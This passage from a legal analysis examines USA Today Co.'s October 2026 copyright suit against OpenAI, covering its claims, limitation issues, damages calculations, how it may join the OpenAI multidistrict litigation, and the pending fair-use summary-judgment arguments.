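| USA Today, October 2026 | 19 | OpenAI | Direct and vicarious infringement; CMI removal | GPT-3 and later models for training; GPT-5.6 for answers |

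USA Today Co. brought the same kinds of claim as the Richner publishers, and both left out almost all the claims that had failed in the older cases. Rothwell Figg had represented the Times and the Daily News papers when many of those claims failed. The accounts of the USA Today complaint mention no state-law claims.

The missing trademark claim is a little surprising because USA Today should pass the federal dilution test of nationwide fame more easily than almost any other newspaper. But the publishers would also need examples of ChatGPT harming the newspaper's name, like the recommendations it invented and attributed to the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post. The accounts mention no such examples.

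The accounts also don't mention a contributory infringement claim. That is unsurprising after Cox, and the Richner and Seattle publishers left it out too. The omission would hurt USA Today Co. only if a court held that users, rather than OpenAI, copy the articles in ChatGPT's answers. The company would then depend on its vicarious claim for those answers. The omission would not affect its claims over training, which involves no user, or over the copies of pages that OpenAI's own system fetches.

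### Leaving out Microsoft

Raw Story and AlterNet, Ziff Davis, and apparently U.S. News had all sued OpenAI alone before USA Today Co. did. Rothwell Figg clearly blames Microsoft too. In Daily News' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), drafted only months before the USA Today Co. complaint, the firm wrote that "Microsoft and OpenAI simply take the work product of reporters".

Suing only OpenAI makes the case simpler. Judges had dismissed every CMI removal claim against Microsoft on which they had ruled, and Cox had undermined the theory that Microsoft was liable for helping OpenAI. The remaining claims against Microsoft were mostly for direct infringement, including in Copilot's answers. But USA Today Co. gives up any damages for those answers and loses a very rich defendant. It would also have to get documents from Microsoft as a nonparty, though lawyers in the older suits already have many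 of the relevant ones.

PayAuthors reports that the complaint still cites a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct, but PayAuthors does not quote it. The remark most likely became available through the earlier litigation. It could help prove that OpenAI infringed wilfully, if the executive knew about the conduct and was not just complaining about a business partner.

Business ties could also explain the choice, as Bauder (2024) reported they did for Raw Story and AlterNet. USA Today Co. also has a relationship with Microsoft, which named the USA Today Network in October 2024 as a source for Copilot Daily, its spoken news summary. But nobody has reported the company giving this reason, and the legal reasons alone would be enough.

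### The company's licensing deals

USA Today Co. has also licensed its journalism to Perplexity, whose chatbot searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. Columbia Journalism Review describes the deal as part of Perplexity's move beyond its first, revenue-sharing programme for publishers. The same article counted nearly twenty media groups with licensing deals with OpenAI. None of the accounts lists USA Today Co. among them or mentions negotiations between it and OpenAI.

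The Perplexity deal could be useful in court, because a publisher that claims lost licence fees as market harm has to show that somebody would pay them. Judge Chhabria refused to count such fees in Meta's case, but that case was about training. Perplexity's product depends on retrieval, so a licence with it is closer to the conduct in Exhibit B. OpenAI would be arguing that it may use without payment what a smaller competitor agreed to license. It could reply that the deal covers other things, such as data feeds or promotion, and that companies often pay to avoid being sued.

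OpenAI was still signing agreements with publishers that autumn. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) lists new partnerships with India's two largest newspaper groups and reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. USA Today Co. may be hoping for a similar outcome, though it has opened with an aggressive demand. Editor and Publisher reports that it asked the court to destroy any GPT model trained on its journalism.

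### Evidence from a recent model

Most of the earlier publishers tested models that OpenAI has since replaced. The Richner publishers had to rely on other people's tests because, they said, OpenAI had withdrawn the models. The USA Today publishers collected answers from GPT-5.6, a recent model but no longer the newest, since The Seattle Times and Newsday had listed GPT-6 Astra a month earlier.

Recent answers help to justify a court order against future copying, because a judge is more likely to grant one if the problem persists than if OpenAI fixed it in an earlier model. They also make it harder for OpenAI to claim that it has solved the problem. After the Times sued, OpenAI had nearly three years to improve its safeguards.

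The disadvantage is that OpenAI could ask the court to set GPT-5.6 aside, as Judge Stein did with nine other models in Ziff Davis's case. If a judge agreed, the publishers would have to wait to use their most recent evidence while the case proceeded on GPT-3 and other old models, where the time limit causes them the most trouble.

### The three-year limit

USA Today Co. sued on 8 October 2026, so its claims over anything OpenAI did on or after 8 October 2023 are in time. That covers the GPT-5.6 answers and any copying to train models built since then. The evidence about WebText and GPT-3 concerns earlier conduct, because OpenAI had assembled the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by 2020. GPT-4, released in March 2023, also predates the cutoff.

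For the older copying, the publishers rely on the discovery rule, so their claims depend on what they knew or should have found out before 8 October 2023. By then ChatGPT had been famous for ten months and several book authors had sued OpenAI. In April 2023, The Times had approached OpenAI and Microsoft about its articles, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI can ask why the country's largest newspaper chain was slower to suspect copying.

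The publishers have reasonable answers. The Times made its complaint public only when it sued on 27 December 2023, after the cut-off. The authors' suits were about books. Judge Stein has already refused, in the Times's case, to treat general news about OpenAI's training data as a warning to a particular publisher.

The WebText list is a bigger problem for the publishers because it names individual websites. Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024) described the list in March 2024, so it was public by then at the latest. It belongs to OpenAI's material on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and may have been online for years before the article. If so, the list is the publishers' best evidence of copying, but also OpenAI's best evidence that they sued too late. The publishers would reply that nobody at a newspaper had reason to look through a technical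 page about an obscure language model. That was true in 2019, but it is less convincing for the summer of 2023, when every large publisher had heard of OpenAI.

A judge probably won't decide early in the case whether the time limit bars the claims. OpenAI has to prove that defence, and it depends on what people at Gannett knew in 2023. Relevant evidence would include emails about ChatGPT and the date the company first blocked OpenAI's crawler, if it did.

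The result could considerably affect the size of any award. In Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner whose claim is timely can recover damages no matter when the infringement happened. If the discovery rule makes the claims over WebText and GPT-3 timely, the publishers can seek full damages for them. If it doesn't, they will have to show that OpenAI copied their articles again after October 2023, and they will need OpenAI's undisclosed records of its later training data to do so.

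## The demand for more than $250 million compared with other publishers' demands

USA Today Co. and its affiliates are seeking more than $250 million in damages, Editor and Publisher reports. They also want a jury trial and a court order to destroy GPT models trained on their articles. *「USA Today」運営元など19媒体、OpenAIを著作権侵害で提訴* (久遠, 2026), written for Japanese media executives, gives the same figure. The two reports may not be independent, because Reuters broke the story and other outlets followed it.

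Neither report explains how the publishers reached the figure, and PayAuthors omits the figure from its summary of the complaint. The lawyers may have multiplied a number of articles by an award per article, estimated lost licence fees, or picked a large round number.

The publishers are asking for more than $250 million, but no court has found that OpenAI owes them anything, and the demand does not cap what they could win. Under Rule 54(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court deciding a contested case gives the winner whatever it is entitled to, even if it asked for less. A jury could set the amount, because the Supreme Court held in Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television (1998) that either side can insist on a jury for statutory damages. The judge in that case had awarded $8.8 million for 440 television episodes shown without a licence, and the jury at the retrial awarded $31.68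 million.

The destruction order might cost OpenAI more than the damages. The Daily News papers asked for one in 2024, and Michigan Public (2024) quoted the psychology professor Gary Marcus, who said retraining could cost about $100 million for earlier models and "a billion or even multiple billions for future models". The $250 million is about 0.03% of the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI was heading towards in March 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. But a judge does not have to order destruction, and may hesitate to scrap a model over 19 newspapers that supplied a tiny part of its training data.

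### What the other publishers asked for

Only two of the earlier news suits are known to indicate the total amount sought. The New York Times (2026) kept its claim to "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages" in the revised complaint it proposed in June. Maio reported in *9 more newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft* that the nine MediaNews Group papers asked for "in excess of $10 billion".

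| Suit | Damages demanded | Titles | Demand per title |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | "Billions of dollars" | 1, plus Wirecutter | Billions |
| Raw Story and AlterNet; The Intercept | At least $2,500 per violation | 3 | Depends on the number of violations |
| Daily News | Unspecified | 8 | None |
| Ziff Davis | No total known | More than 45 | None |
| Nine regional newspapers | More than $10 billion | 9 | About $1.1 billion |
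| Richner | Statutory and actual damages, profits and fees; no total reported | Nearly 400 | None |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | No total known | 2 | None |
| USA Today | More than $250 million | 19 | About $13.2 million |

The digital outlets' rate of $2,500 per violation, which Bauder reported, can also produce a large total. The Intercept counted 6,484 of its web addresses in OpenAI's list for WebText. At one violation per address, the total would be $16.2 million. Raw Story and AlterNet had published more than 400,000 pieces between them. If OpenAI had stripped the byline from every one, the minimum would have been $1 billion. Judge McMahon dismissed their suit because she saw no injury.

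The nine papers demanded about 84 times as much per title as USA Today Co. did, although Rothwell Figg represents both. The difference is little indication of the strength of either case, because copyright law awards damages for each work, and a title may have published a few thousand articles or several million. The five news plaintiffs whose claims are before Judge Stein on summary judgment have 19 outlets between them, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The USA Today suit also involves 19 papers, but its publishers allege copying of hundreds of thousands of works, while the five plaintiffs assert 10.8 million.

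The gap between the two demands is smaller per article than per newspaper, but it remains. The nine papers alleged that the companies took "millions" of articles. If they meant three million, they were asking for about $3,300 per article. If USA Today Co. means 300,000, it is asking for about $830 per article. Microsoft was also a defendant in the nine-paper suit, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference, because a publisher gets only one statutory award per work from jointly liable defendants, however many there are. The lawyers may have been more cautious the second time, or the USA Today papers may have fewer articles that qualify for statutory damages.

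### How many articles make $250 million

The statutory ranges allow several routes to the figure:

- 333,333 works at $750, the ordinary minimum;
- 8,333 works at $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement;
- 1,667 works at $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement;
- 100,000 CMI violations at $2,500, the minimum for each.

"Hundreds of thousands" of articles could mean anything from 200,000 to just under a million. At the minimum award of $750 each, the total would be between $150 million and $750 million, a range that includes the publishers' demand. If they proved that OpenAI infringed every article, and every article qualified for its own award, $250 million would be a modest result.

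The only exact count reported from the complaint is 83,266 WebText entries from usatoday.com. At $750 each, they would bring in $62.4 million. If each entry also earned the $2,500 minimum for a removed byline, the total would be $270.6 million. The publishers could plausibly have reached "more than $250 million" this way, from one newspaper and one dataset, but nobody has reported that they did. OpenAI would probably object that they were collecting twice for the same copying. The publishers would reply that taking an article and removing its byline are separate wrongs.

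The CMI figures also depend on what counts as a violation. If OpenAI removed CMI from the same article for WebText, WebText2 and its version of Common Crawl, the publishers could argue that this was three violations. They would then need about 33,333 articles to reach $250 million at the minimum rate.

But OpenAI could end up owing none of the CMI damages. It argued in its September brief that its software extracted the useful text from each page and was never designed to remove bylines. The company relied on McGucken v. Shutterstock, a 2026 Second Circuit decision about a photo agency that stripped hidden data from every uploaded image. The court ruled for the agency because the agency had stripped the data mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. If Judge Stein applies that reasoning to text extraction, the number of missing bylines won't matter.

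### The 10.8 million works in the older cases

In theory, the news plaintiffs have a much larger claim. Rijo reported that they had identified more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 that The New York Times published between 1928 and 2024. The table shows these counts, and the two for USA Today, multiplied by each of the three main statutory amounts.

| Works counted | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
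|---|---|---|---|
| 83,266 usatoday.com entries in WebText | $62.4 million | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 333,333 articles, as an illustration for USA Today | $250 million | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 6,030,928 Times articles | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| 10.8 million works of all the news plaintiffs | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

The $750 column shows that the Times didn't need an aggressive theory to claim "billions". The right-hand column has little practical use, because nobody expects a jury to award $1.62 trillion, nearly twice the valuation OpenAI was approaching in March. OpenAI would also argue that such an award violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Since 1919, the Supreme Court has read that guarantee as forbidding statutory penalties wholly out of proportion to the offence.

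The $8.1 billion minimum assumes that all 10.8 million works count, which OpenAI disputes. It says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of them in the training data, which would reduce the minimum to about $4.7 billion. The publishers might recover damages for some of the others if OpenAI or Microsoft copied them in another way, such as by fetching them to answer a question.

OpenAI also objects to the quality of the works, citing examples such as sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. A list of snow totals may contain nothing that copyright protects, in which case no damages are due for it. But if it has just enough original wording to qualify, the minimum award is $750, the same as for a year-long investigation. More than 95% of the Times works predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds were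 published before 1981. Their age doesn't disqualify them, but a jury might see little reason to award more than the minimum for a weather report from 1955.

The publishers are asking Judge Stein to find infringement now for only some of the 10.8 million works they assert. For the Times and the Daily News papers, the request covers articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis uses a different pair of thresholds. A jury would decide about articles that fall short, so even if the publishers win, they could receive damages for far fewer works than they assert.

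### Counting articles or issues

The dispute over whether to count articles or issues could change these totals the most. The news plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to rule that they can collect for each article.

If the court counted issues rather than articles, the minimum statutory damages for the Times would fall from $4.5 billion to about $26 million, and even the maximum for wilful infringement would be about $5.3 billion. This estimate assumes about 35,000 issues, the number a daily paper publishes in the 97 years the Times's claim covers. It is rough because recent articles may have appeared only online and belong to no printed issue. The 73,000 registrations that the Daily News papers held in 2024, which covered whole issues, would be worth about $55 million at the minimum.

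Both sides can cite Second Circuit precedent. In Bryant v. Media Right Productions (2010), the court allowed only one award for each music album because the copyright owners had issued the songs together as albums. In a 2016 case against the music service MP3tunes, it allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually. A newspaper can argue that its website publishes each article separately, with its own address and readers, and that OpenAI copied web pages. OpenAI can reply that the publisher issued the articles together in print and registered them that way. The publishers seem to have the better argument for recent journalism, but their argument is much weaker for a 1941 edition that readers could originally buy only as a whole.

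If 333,333 infringed USA Today Co. articles appeared in issues of forty articles each, they would make up 8,333 issues, worth $6.25 million at the minimum. The publishers would then need the full $30,000 per issue to reach $250 million. Most of the USA Today papers' work in WebText and Common Crawl presumably came from their websites, which should help them argue for counting by article.

### Registration and wilful infringement

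An owner who registered an article too late cannot claim statutory damages for it. If half of the 333,333 articles were registered late, the minimum would fall to $125 million. The publishers could still claim actual losses for that half, but at an assumed licence fee of $5 an article, this would add less than $1 million. None of the accounts of the complaint gives the number of registered articles or their registration dates, which would be a better guide to the suit's value than the $250 million figure.

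The papers could register their printed issues in bulk, but registration of their web-only stories is more doubtful. The Copyright Office was still considering bulk registration for frequently updated news sites in January 2024, according to Nieman Lab, and introduced it that July. A publisher that used it could protect stories that GPT-5.6 retrieved in 2026, but it came years too late for articles that OpenAI had copied to train GPT-3.

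The CMI claim does not depend on registration, so USA Today Co. could still recover damages under it for articles that were registered late. If OpenAI had unlawfully removed the bylines from 100,000 such articles, the minimum damages would be $250 million.

Proof of wilful infringement raises the maximum award per article fivefold but doesn't change the $750 minimum. For 333,333 articles, the minimum total would stay at $250 million and the maximum would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion. The practical effect could be smaller, since a jury that thinks $1,000 an article is fair can award that whether or not the infringement was wilful. If OpenAI proved that it had no reason to know it was infringing, the court could award as little as $200 an article, or $66.7 million in total. That would be hard to prove, because OpenAI has said leading models can't be trained without copyrighted material.

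OpenAI's better defence against the charge of wilfulness is that it honestly believed training was fair use. Two California judges agreed with that view of training in 2025, though on different facts. According to Rijo, the Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's belief could be reasonable even if it is wrong. It is easier to defend for training than for an answer that reprints most of an article, and harder to defend after a publisher has complained, so the jury might not treat all the articles alike.

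### The Anthropic settlement as a benchmark

The best-known price for copyrighted text in an AI case is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers in September 2025. *Plaintiffs Propose Plan for Landmark $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Process with Anthropic* quotes the plaintiffs as calling it "the largest publicly reported copyright recovery in history". *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered about 480,000 books at a little over $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, which is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement.

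At $3,000 an article, $250 million would pay for 83,333 articles. That is very close to the 83,266 entries from usatoday.com, which would come to $249.8 million. The lawyers could have started from the Anthropic price, but the match may well be a coincidence. The suit covers 18 other newspapers, and it would be odd to leave them out of the calculation. The two statutory minimums also give a total above $250 million for the same 83,266 entries, so the demand fits more than one explanation.

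If the publishers applied the Anthropic price of $3,000 per work to all the articles in their allegations, their demand would be much larger, at $600 million for 200,000 articles or $1.5 billion for 500,000. At the same price, the demand would be $32.4 billion for the 10.8 million works in the older cases.

There are good reasons for a claim over a news article to settle for less than one over a book. Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. Before it settled, Judge Alsup had rejected fair use, its main defence to the remaining claims, and ordered a trial on damages, including whether the infringement was wilful. OpenAI can still argue fair use against the newspapers, and it mostly copied their articles from web pages that the publishers had put online themselves.

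The book settlement also avoided two of the disputes that make the newspapers' totals uncertain. The class included only books that met its registration deadlines, so books registered too late were already excluded. Each book was clearly one work, so there was no dispute like the one over whether each newspaper article or each issue counts as a work. A book also usually takes longer to write than a news story and costs more to buy, which would matter to a jury choosing an amount within the statutory range.

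The book authors suing OpenAI in the same court have claims closer to those of the Anthropic plaintiffs. In September, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked Judge Stein to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating their books as well as by training on them. The closest parallel in the news cases is OpenAI's acquisition of more than 1.8 million Times articles, dating from 1987 to 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes texts for language research. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development. At $750 an article, damages for that collection alone would be about $1.35 billion, though breaking the terms of a legitimate licence differs from downloading from a pirate site. The accounts of the USA Today complaint describe no comparable acquisition. The publishers could look for paywalled articles in Common Crawl,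 whose crawler can capture them because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription.

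## Whether the suit was joined to the other cases, and what the pending fair use ruling could do to it

When USA Today Co. sued, Judge Stein was already considering whether OpenAI's use of news articles was fair use. His ruling could decide much of the new case, though how directly depends partly on whether the court has grouped the suit with the older ones. Reports often describe similar lawsuits as "joined", which can mean any of four arrangements with different effects.

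### Four kinds of joining

The loosest is informal coordination, in which lawyers or judges in separate cases might agree to share an expert or line up their deadlines, as Judge Stein and a California judge did before the MDL existed. This needs no court order and doesn't change the legal status of either case.

A court can also give a new case to a judge who already has a similar one. The Manhattan court normally picks judges at random, but a plaintiff can mark its suit as related to an earlier one, and the judge in the earlier case then decides whether to take it. If the judge does, the cases have the same judge but not necessarily the same evidence, deadlines or lead lawyers.

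A publisher in the OpenAI multidistrict litigation (MDL) works under common orders, and lead counsel speak for it on most matters until its case is ready for trial. It still keeps its own case number and gets its own judgment.

Under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can consolidate cases already in the same court, either for part of the work or for everything up to and including the trial. OpenAI asked to consolidate the early news suits in 2024, as a list of filings at Law360 shows, and Judge Stein agreed. Consolidated cases stay legally separate, so the losing side in one can appeal immediately while the others continue, as the Supreme Court held in Hall v. Hall (2018). OpenAI's summary judgment motion of September 2026 still has five case numbers on its cover.

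### How a Manhattan suit enters a Manhattan MDL

The judicial panel that created the MDL can add cases from other districts. When its clerk learns of a similar suit, they issue a conditional transfer order, and the parties have seven days to object. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that a suit by Emmerich Newspapers in the Southern District of Mississippi has reached this stage. A second newspaper suit, by Boone Newsmedia, was still in the same district at the time of the report.

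When a publisher sues in Manhattan, the panel does not need to transfer the case. Its Rule 7.2 leaves such cases to the local court, where a party asks for assignment to the MDL judge. In practice, the publisher marks its suit as related, Judge Stein accepts it, and the court adds it to the MDL. Judge Stein could accept a case without the court adding it to the MDL, so a report that he has a case does not prove that it is in the MDL.

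The route also affects where a trial happens. Under Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss (1998), an MDL judge must send transferred cases back to their original courts for trial unless the parties agree otherwise. Judge Stein could himself try a case that began in Manhattan.

### Where the other later suits went

| Suit | Where it began | Before Judge Stein? | In the MDL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Delaware | Yes | Yes |
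| Nine regional newspapers | Manhattan | Yes | Probably |
| U.S. News | Manhattan | Yes | Probably |
| John Carreyrou and other authors | California | Yes | Yes |
| Richner | Manhattan | Not reported by 31 August 2026 | Not reported |
| The Seattle Times and Newsday | Manhattan | Not reported | Not reported |

The record is clearest for Ziff Davis's suit. The cover of OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) lists both the MDL's number and the suit's own, so the suit joined the MDL but remained a separate case.

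The entries for the nine newspapers and U.S. News depend on Judge Stein's order asking why their cases should not be paused. He could issue that order only if he had the cases. This is consistent with his managing them as part of the MDL but doesn't quite prove that he was. Chat GPT Is Eating the World did not report whether he then paused them.

Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and other authors had sued eight AI companies together in California. The parties agreed to split off the claims against OpenAI and move them to New York. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *John Carreyrou's copyright suit v. OpenAI now officially joined with MDL cases* gives the new case number before Judge Stein. These steps did not consolidate the case with the others, although "joined" in the headline could suggest they did.

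The records for the 2026 newspaper suits are less complete. The 31 August map of AI copyright cases in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) lists a judge for most of the Manhattan suits but not for Richner, which the local papers had filed more than two months earlier. The Seattle Times and Newsday left the case number blank in their complaint, as plaintiffs do before the clerk assigns one.

Gracenote, which sells data about films and television, sued OpenAI in Manhattan on 10 March 2026. Law360's *Gracenote Media Services, LLC v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists the judge as Sidney Stein, who is also hearing the earlier news-publisher cases. The court has dozens of judges, so his assignment is unlikely to be chance, which suggests that new suits against OpenAI there usually go to him.

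### What the record shows for USA Today

The USA Today suit (1:26-cv-08892) is in the same court as the MDL. Nobody has reported a related-case designation, inclusion in the MDL, consolidation, a stay or a schedule, though the court's docket may already contain some of these. PayAuthors, in a summary dated 17 October, gives the district but names no judge. On the suit's connection to the older cases, Chat GPT Is Eating the World says only that it was filed after the MDL had reached summary judgment.

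Judge Stein probably has the case or will get it. The suits by Gracenote, U.S. News and the nine newspapers all went to him. According to the blog, the new suit makes the same three claims that remain in the Times's case against OpenAI, so it would be hard to argue that the cases are unrelated. For the claims to match, the Times must have revived its claim about removed bylines, which Judge Stein dismissed in April 2025 with permission to try again.

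The publishers' choice of Rothwell Figg is weaker evidence. The firm has good reason to want a judge who knows the subject, but sharing a law firm with the Times does not make USA Today Co. part of the Times's case or show that the two companies planned anything together. Courts usually restrict confidential evidence to the case in which a party produced it, so Rothwell Figg may need permission to use confidential evidence from one suit in another.

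If Judge Stein has the suit, he will probably ask USA Today Co. the same question he asked U.S. News and the nine newspapers. A pause would save the publishers legal fees but stop them from gathering evidence about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could replace before the case resumed.

### The September motions

OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news plaintiffs all moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs filed a parallel motion for the book authors the same day.

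OpenAI asked Judge Stein to rule that training its models on news was fair use, that fetching news pages to answer questions was fair use or licensed, and that the byline claims fail. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its motion that a claim about any particular answer resembling an article would need a separate analysis. Microsoft asked for judgment on all the claims against it in the Times and Daily News cases.

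In a combined 92-page brief, the publishers asked the court to hold the companies liable for copying at five stages. Rijo lists four of them as acquisition, training, grounding (the publishers' word for RAG) and outputs. The description of the fifth is blacked out in the court's public copy. The publishers pressed the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, because they thought the same claims against OpenAI should wait until the judge had decided their request to penalise OpenAI over missing evidence.

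In November Judge Stein told the publishers to bring the grounding and output claims against OpenAI by 25 November or not at all at this stage, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. If they did, OpenAI's answer is due on 11 December and their reply on 18 December. The final replies on the other motions were originally due on 6 November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), but the judge extended that deadline by two weeks.

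*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge accepted 56 amicus briefs, which come from people and groups outside the case, on 6 November. The News/Media Alliance, ProPublica, the record industry and the actors' and writers' unions support the publishers or authors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures support OpenAI and Microsoft. A few briefs, including one from the law professor Matthew Sag, support neither side. OpenAI nevertheless quoted Sag's brief in a blog post of 30 October, which Rijo describes as a selection of 20 filings that back fair use for training. Both descriptions can be accurate, since Sag may think training is usually fair use without wanting OpenAI to win every claim.

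### The argument over training

OpenAI argues that it copied the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, a different purpose from the newspapers'. It says it wanted models that could do many kinds of tasks and did not set out to collect news in particular. It quotes Judge Alsup's description of training as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes".

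The publishers reply that OpenAI's purpose was the same as theirs, because it built a product that tells people the news. They also rely on Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked for a specific justification when someone copies a work for much the same purpose as the original. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their strongest point. The publishers say that the defendants' experts admitted the models did not need news articles to generalise, and that OpenAI therefore had no good reason to take them.

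OpenAI answered on 23 October that the publishers are confusing two products. ChatGPT can discuss current news because it searches the web, not because it was trained on old articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also relied on Judge Stein's own decision that summaries of news articles do not infringe. OpenAI can argue that if an answer reporting the facts is lawful, building a tool to produce such answers should be lawful too.

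The experts' admission helps the publishers less than it seems to. A court might accept that a model needs a broad sample of good writing without needing any one publisher's work. That would fit OpenAI's statement to the House of Lords that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material. But if no single publisher's articles matter much to the finished model, a jury may decide they are worth little money.

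The federal government has taken OpenAI's side on this question. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) has a court stamp dated 1 September, although some press reports gave 3 September. The department argues that training on copyrighted text does not by itself infringe copyright, and that a contrary ruling would slow American AI companies while foreign competitors ignored the rules. It adds that only the largest companies could afford licences, and that most of the fees would go to old media companies with large archives.

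The department addresses only training, and says each stage of building and using a model may raise its own legal questions. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this as a rule that judges each use separately. The department also notes that publishers could still sell access to paywalled or up-to-the-minute content whatever the court decides about training. Its statement therefore gives OpenAI little help with an exhibit like the one in the USA Today complaint, where a model fetched the articles.

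The news plaintiffs responded on 28 September that the statement deserved "no weight at all". According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they objected that the department had filed it before seeing the evidence and had not addressed the Copyright Office's May 2025 report. They also argued that licence fees are small beside what AI developers already spend. Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the department's view of the law. The publishers' objection to the timing seems fair, because much of the dispute concerns what the evidence shows about these particular companies.

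### The argument over retrieval

OpenAI calls its retrieval system Browse. ChatGPT sent its search queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, received links and short snippets, and requested only the pages that looked useful. The model limited how many words from one source could appear in an answer.

OpenAI argues that Browse does research, copying a page only to get at the facts and showing the user a new text. It also says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about involved only Bing's snippets, without any visit to the publishers' websites. The argument is modeled on the Second Circuit's 2015 Google Books decision, in which it mattered that readers saw only short extracts.

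The publishers reply that people who ask ChatGPT for the news want the same thing as people who open a newspaper. They have some good precedent in Manhattan. In Fox News v. TVEyes (2018), the Second Circuit rejected fair use for a service that let clients search television broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The judges thought the search function was somewhat transformative but that the service delivered too much of what Fox sold. OpenAI does not cite the decision in its motion in the news cases. Its natural answer would be that TVEyes played Fox's own footage, while ChatGPT writes its own sentences.

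How closely those sentences follow the article therefore matters a great deal. A court could liken an answer that states a museum's opening hours to a Google Books extract, and an answer that reprints half a Detroit Free Press report to a TVEyes clip. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, made a similar distinction, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

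OpenAI also argues, as a fallback, that the publishers gave permission by not blocking its browsing program. In March 2023, OpenAI announced the program's name and explained how a website could block it with two lines in a robots.txt file. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper took nearly a year to block the program. OpenAI relies on Field v. Google (2006), in which a Nevada court found an implied licence because a website owner knew how to keep Google from storing copies of his pages and chose not to.

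The publishers answer that copyright does not require owners to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The lawsuits are hard for OpenAI to answer, because the Times can hardly have consented in 2024 to copying it had sued over in 2023. OpenAI's consent argument is stronger for the months before each publisher sued or blocked it, so the result could differ from one newspaper to another. For USA Today Co., it would depend on what instructions each of the 19 websites gave OpenAI's bots and when, which the accounts of its complaint do not cover.

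### The argument over market harm

OpenAI's evidence on this factor looks strong for the companies it covers. OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to examine individual users' data, and he found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites less as a result. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised Goldfarb's work without producing an analysis of their own.

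OpenAI also cites the publishers' own tests in its defense. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to its models, including some versions the public cannot use, and got back parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. For those articles, they recovered less than 4.4% of the text on average, while the plaintiffs in the Google Books case had recovered 16% of a book and still lost. The percentages are small partly because the archives are so large. If the 2.6% ceiling applied to the Times alone, parts of up to 157,000 of its articles could still have been recovered.

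The publishers argue that OpenAI must prove that its copying does no harm, including to markets that are only beginning to develop, such as licensing. A judge should therefore weigh the Times's success differently, because a newspaper can gain subscribers and still lose the fees that AI companies would have paid it. The publishers also cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to news sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results, though the figures are secret. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of offering links.

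OpenAI responds that most of this harm doesn't count under copyright law. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit held that copyright does not protect an author from losing a sale when a reader finds the fact they wanted in an extract. By that reasoning, a newspaper that loses readers because ChatGPT tells them the score has suffered a real loss, but not one that copyright protects against. This is probably OpenAI's best legal argument in the dispute, because it rests on a ruling by the court that will hear the appeal.

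With their other theory, market dilution, the publishers try to avoid that problem by pointing to new text that competes with their articles. They calculate from OpenAI's prices that anyone could generate a million news-style articles of 500 words each for about $6,800. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-written publications with four employees. Rijo notes that they quote Judge Chhabria, who thought news articles might be more vulnerable than other writing to this kind of competition.

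The dilution theory lost some of its support in October, when Judge Stein struck from the record a paper on dilution by Tuhin Chakrabarty and an expert's supplemental report that relied on it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The publishers can still use the cost figures and Prism News to show that cheap articles exist, but they also need evidence that readers or advertisers left real newspapers for those articles.

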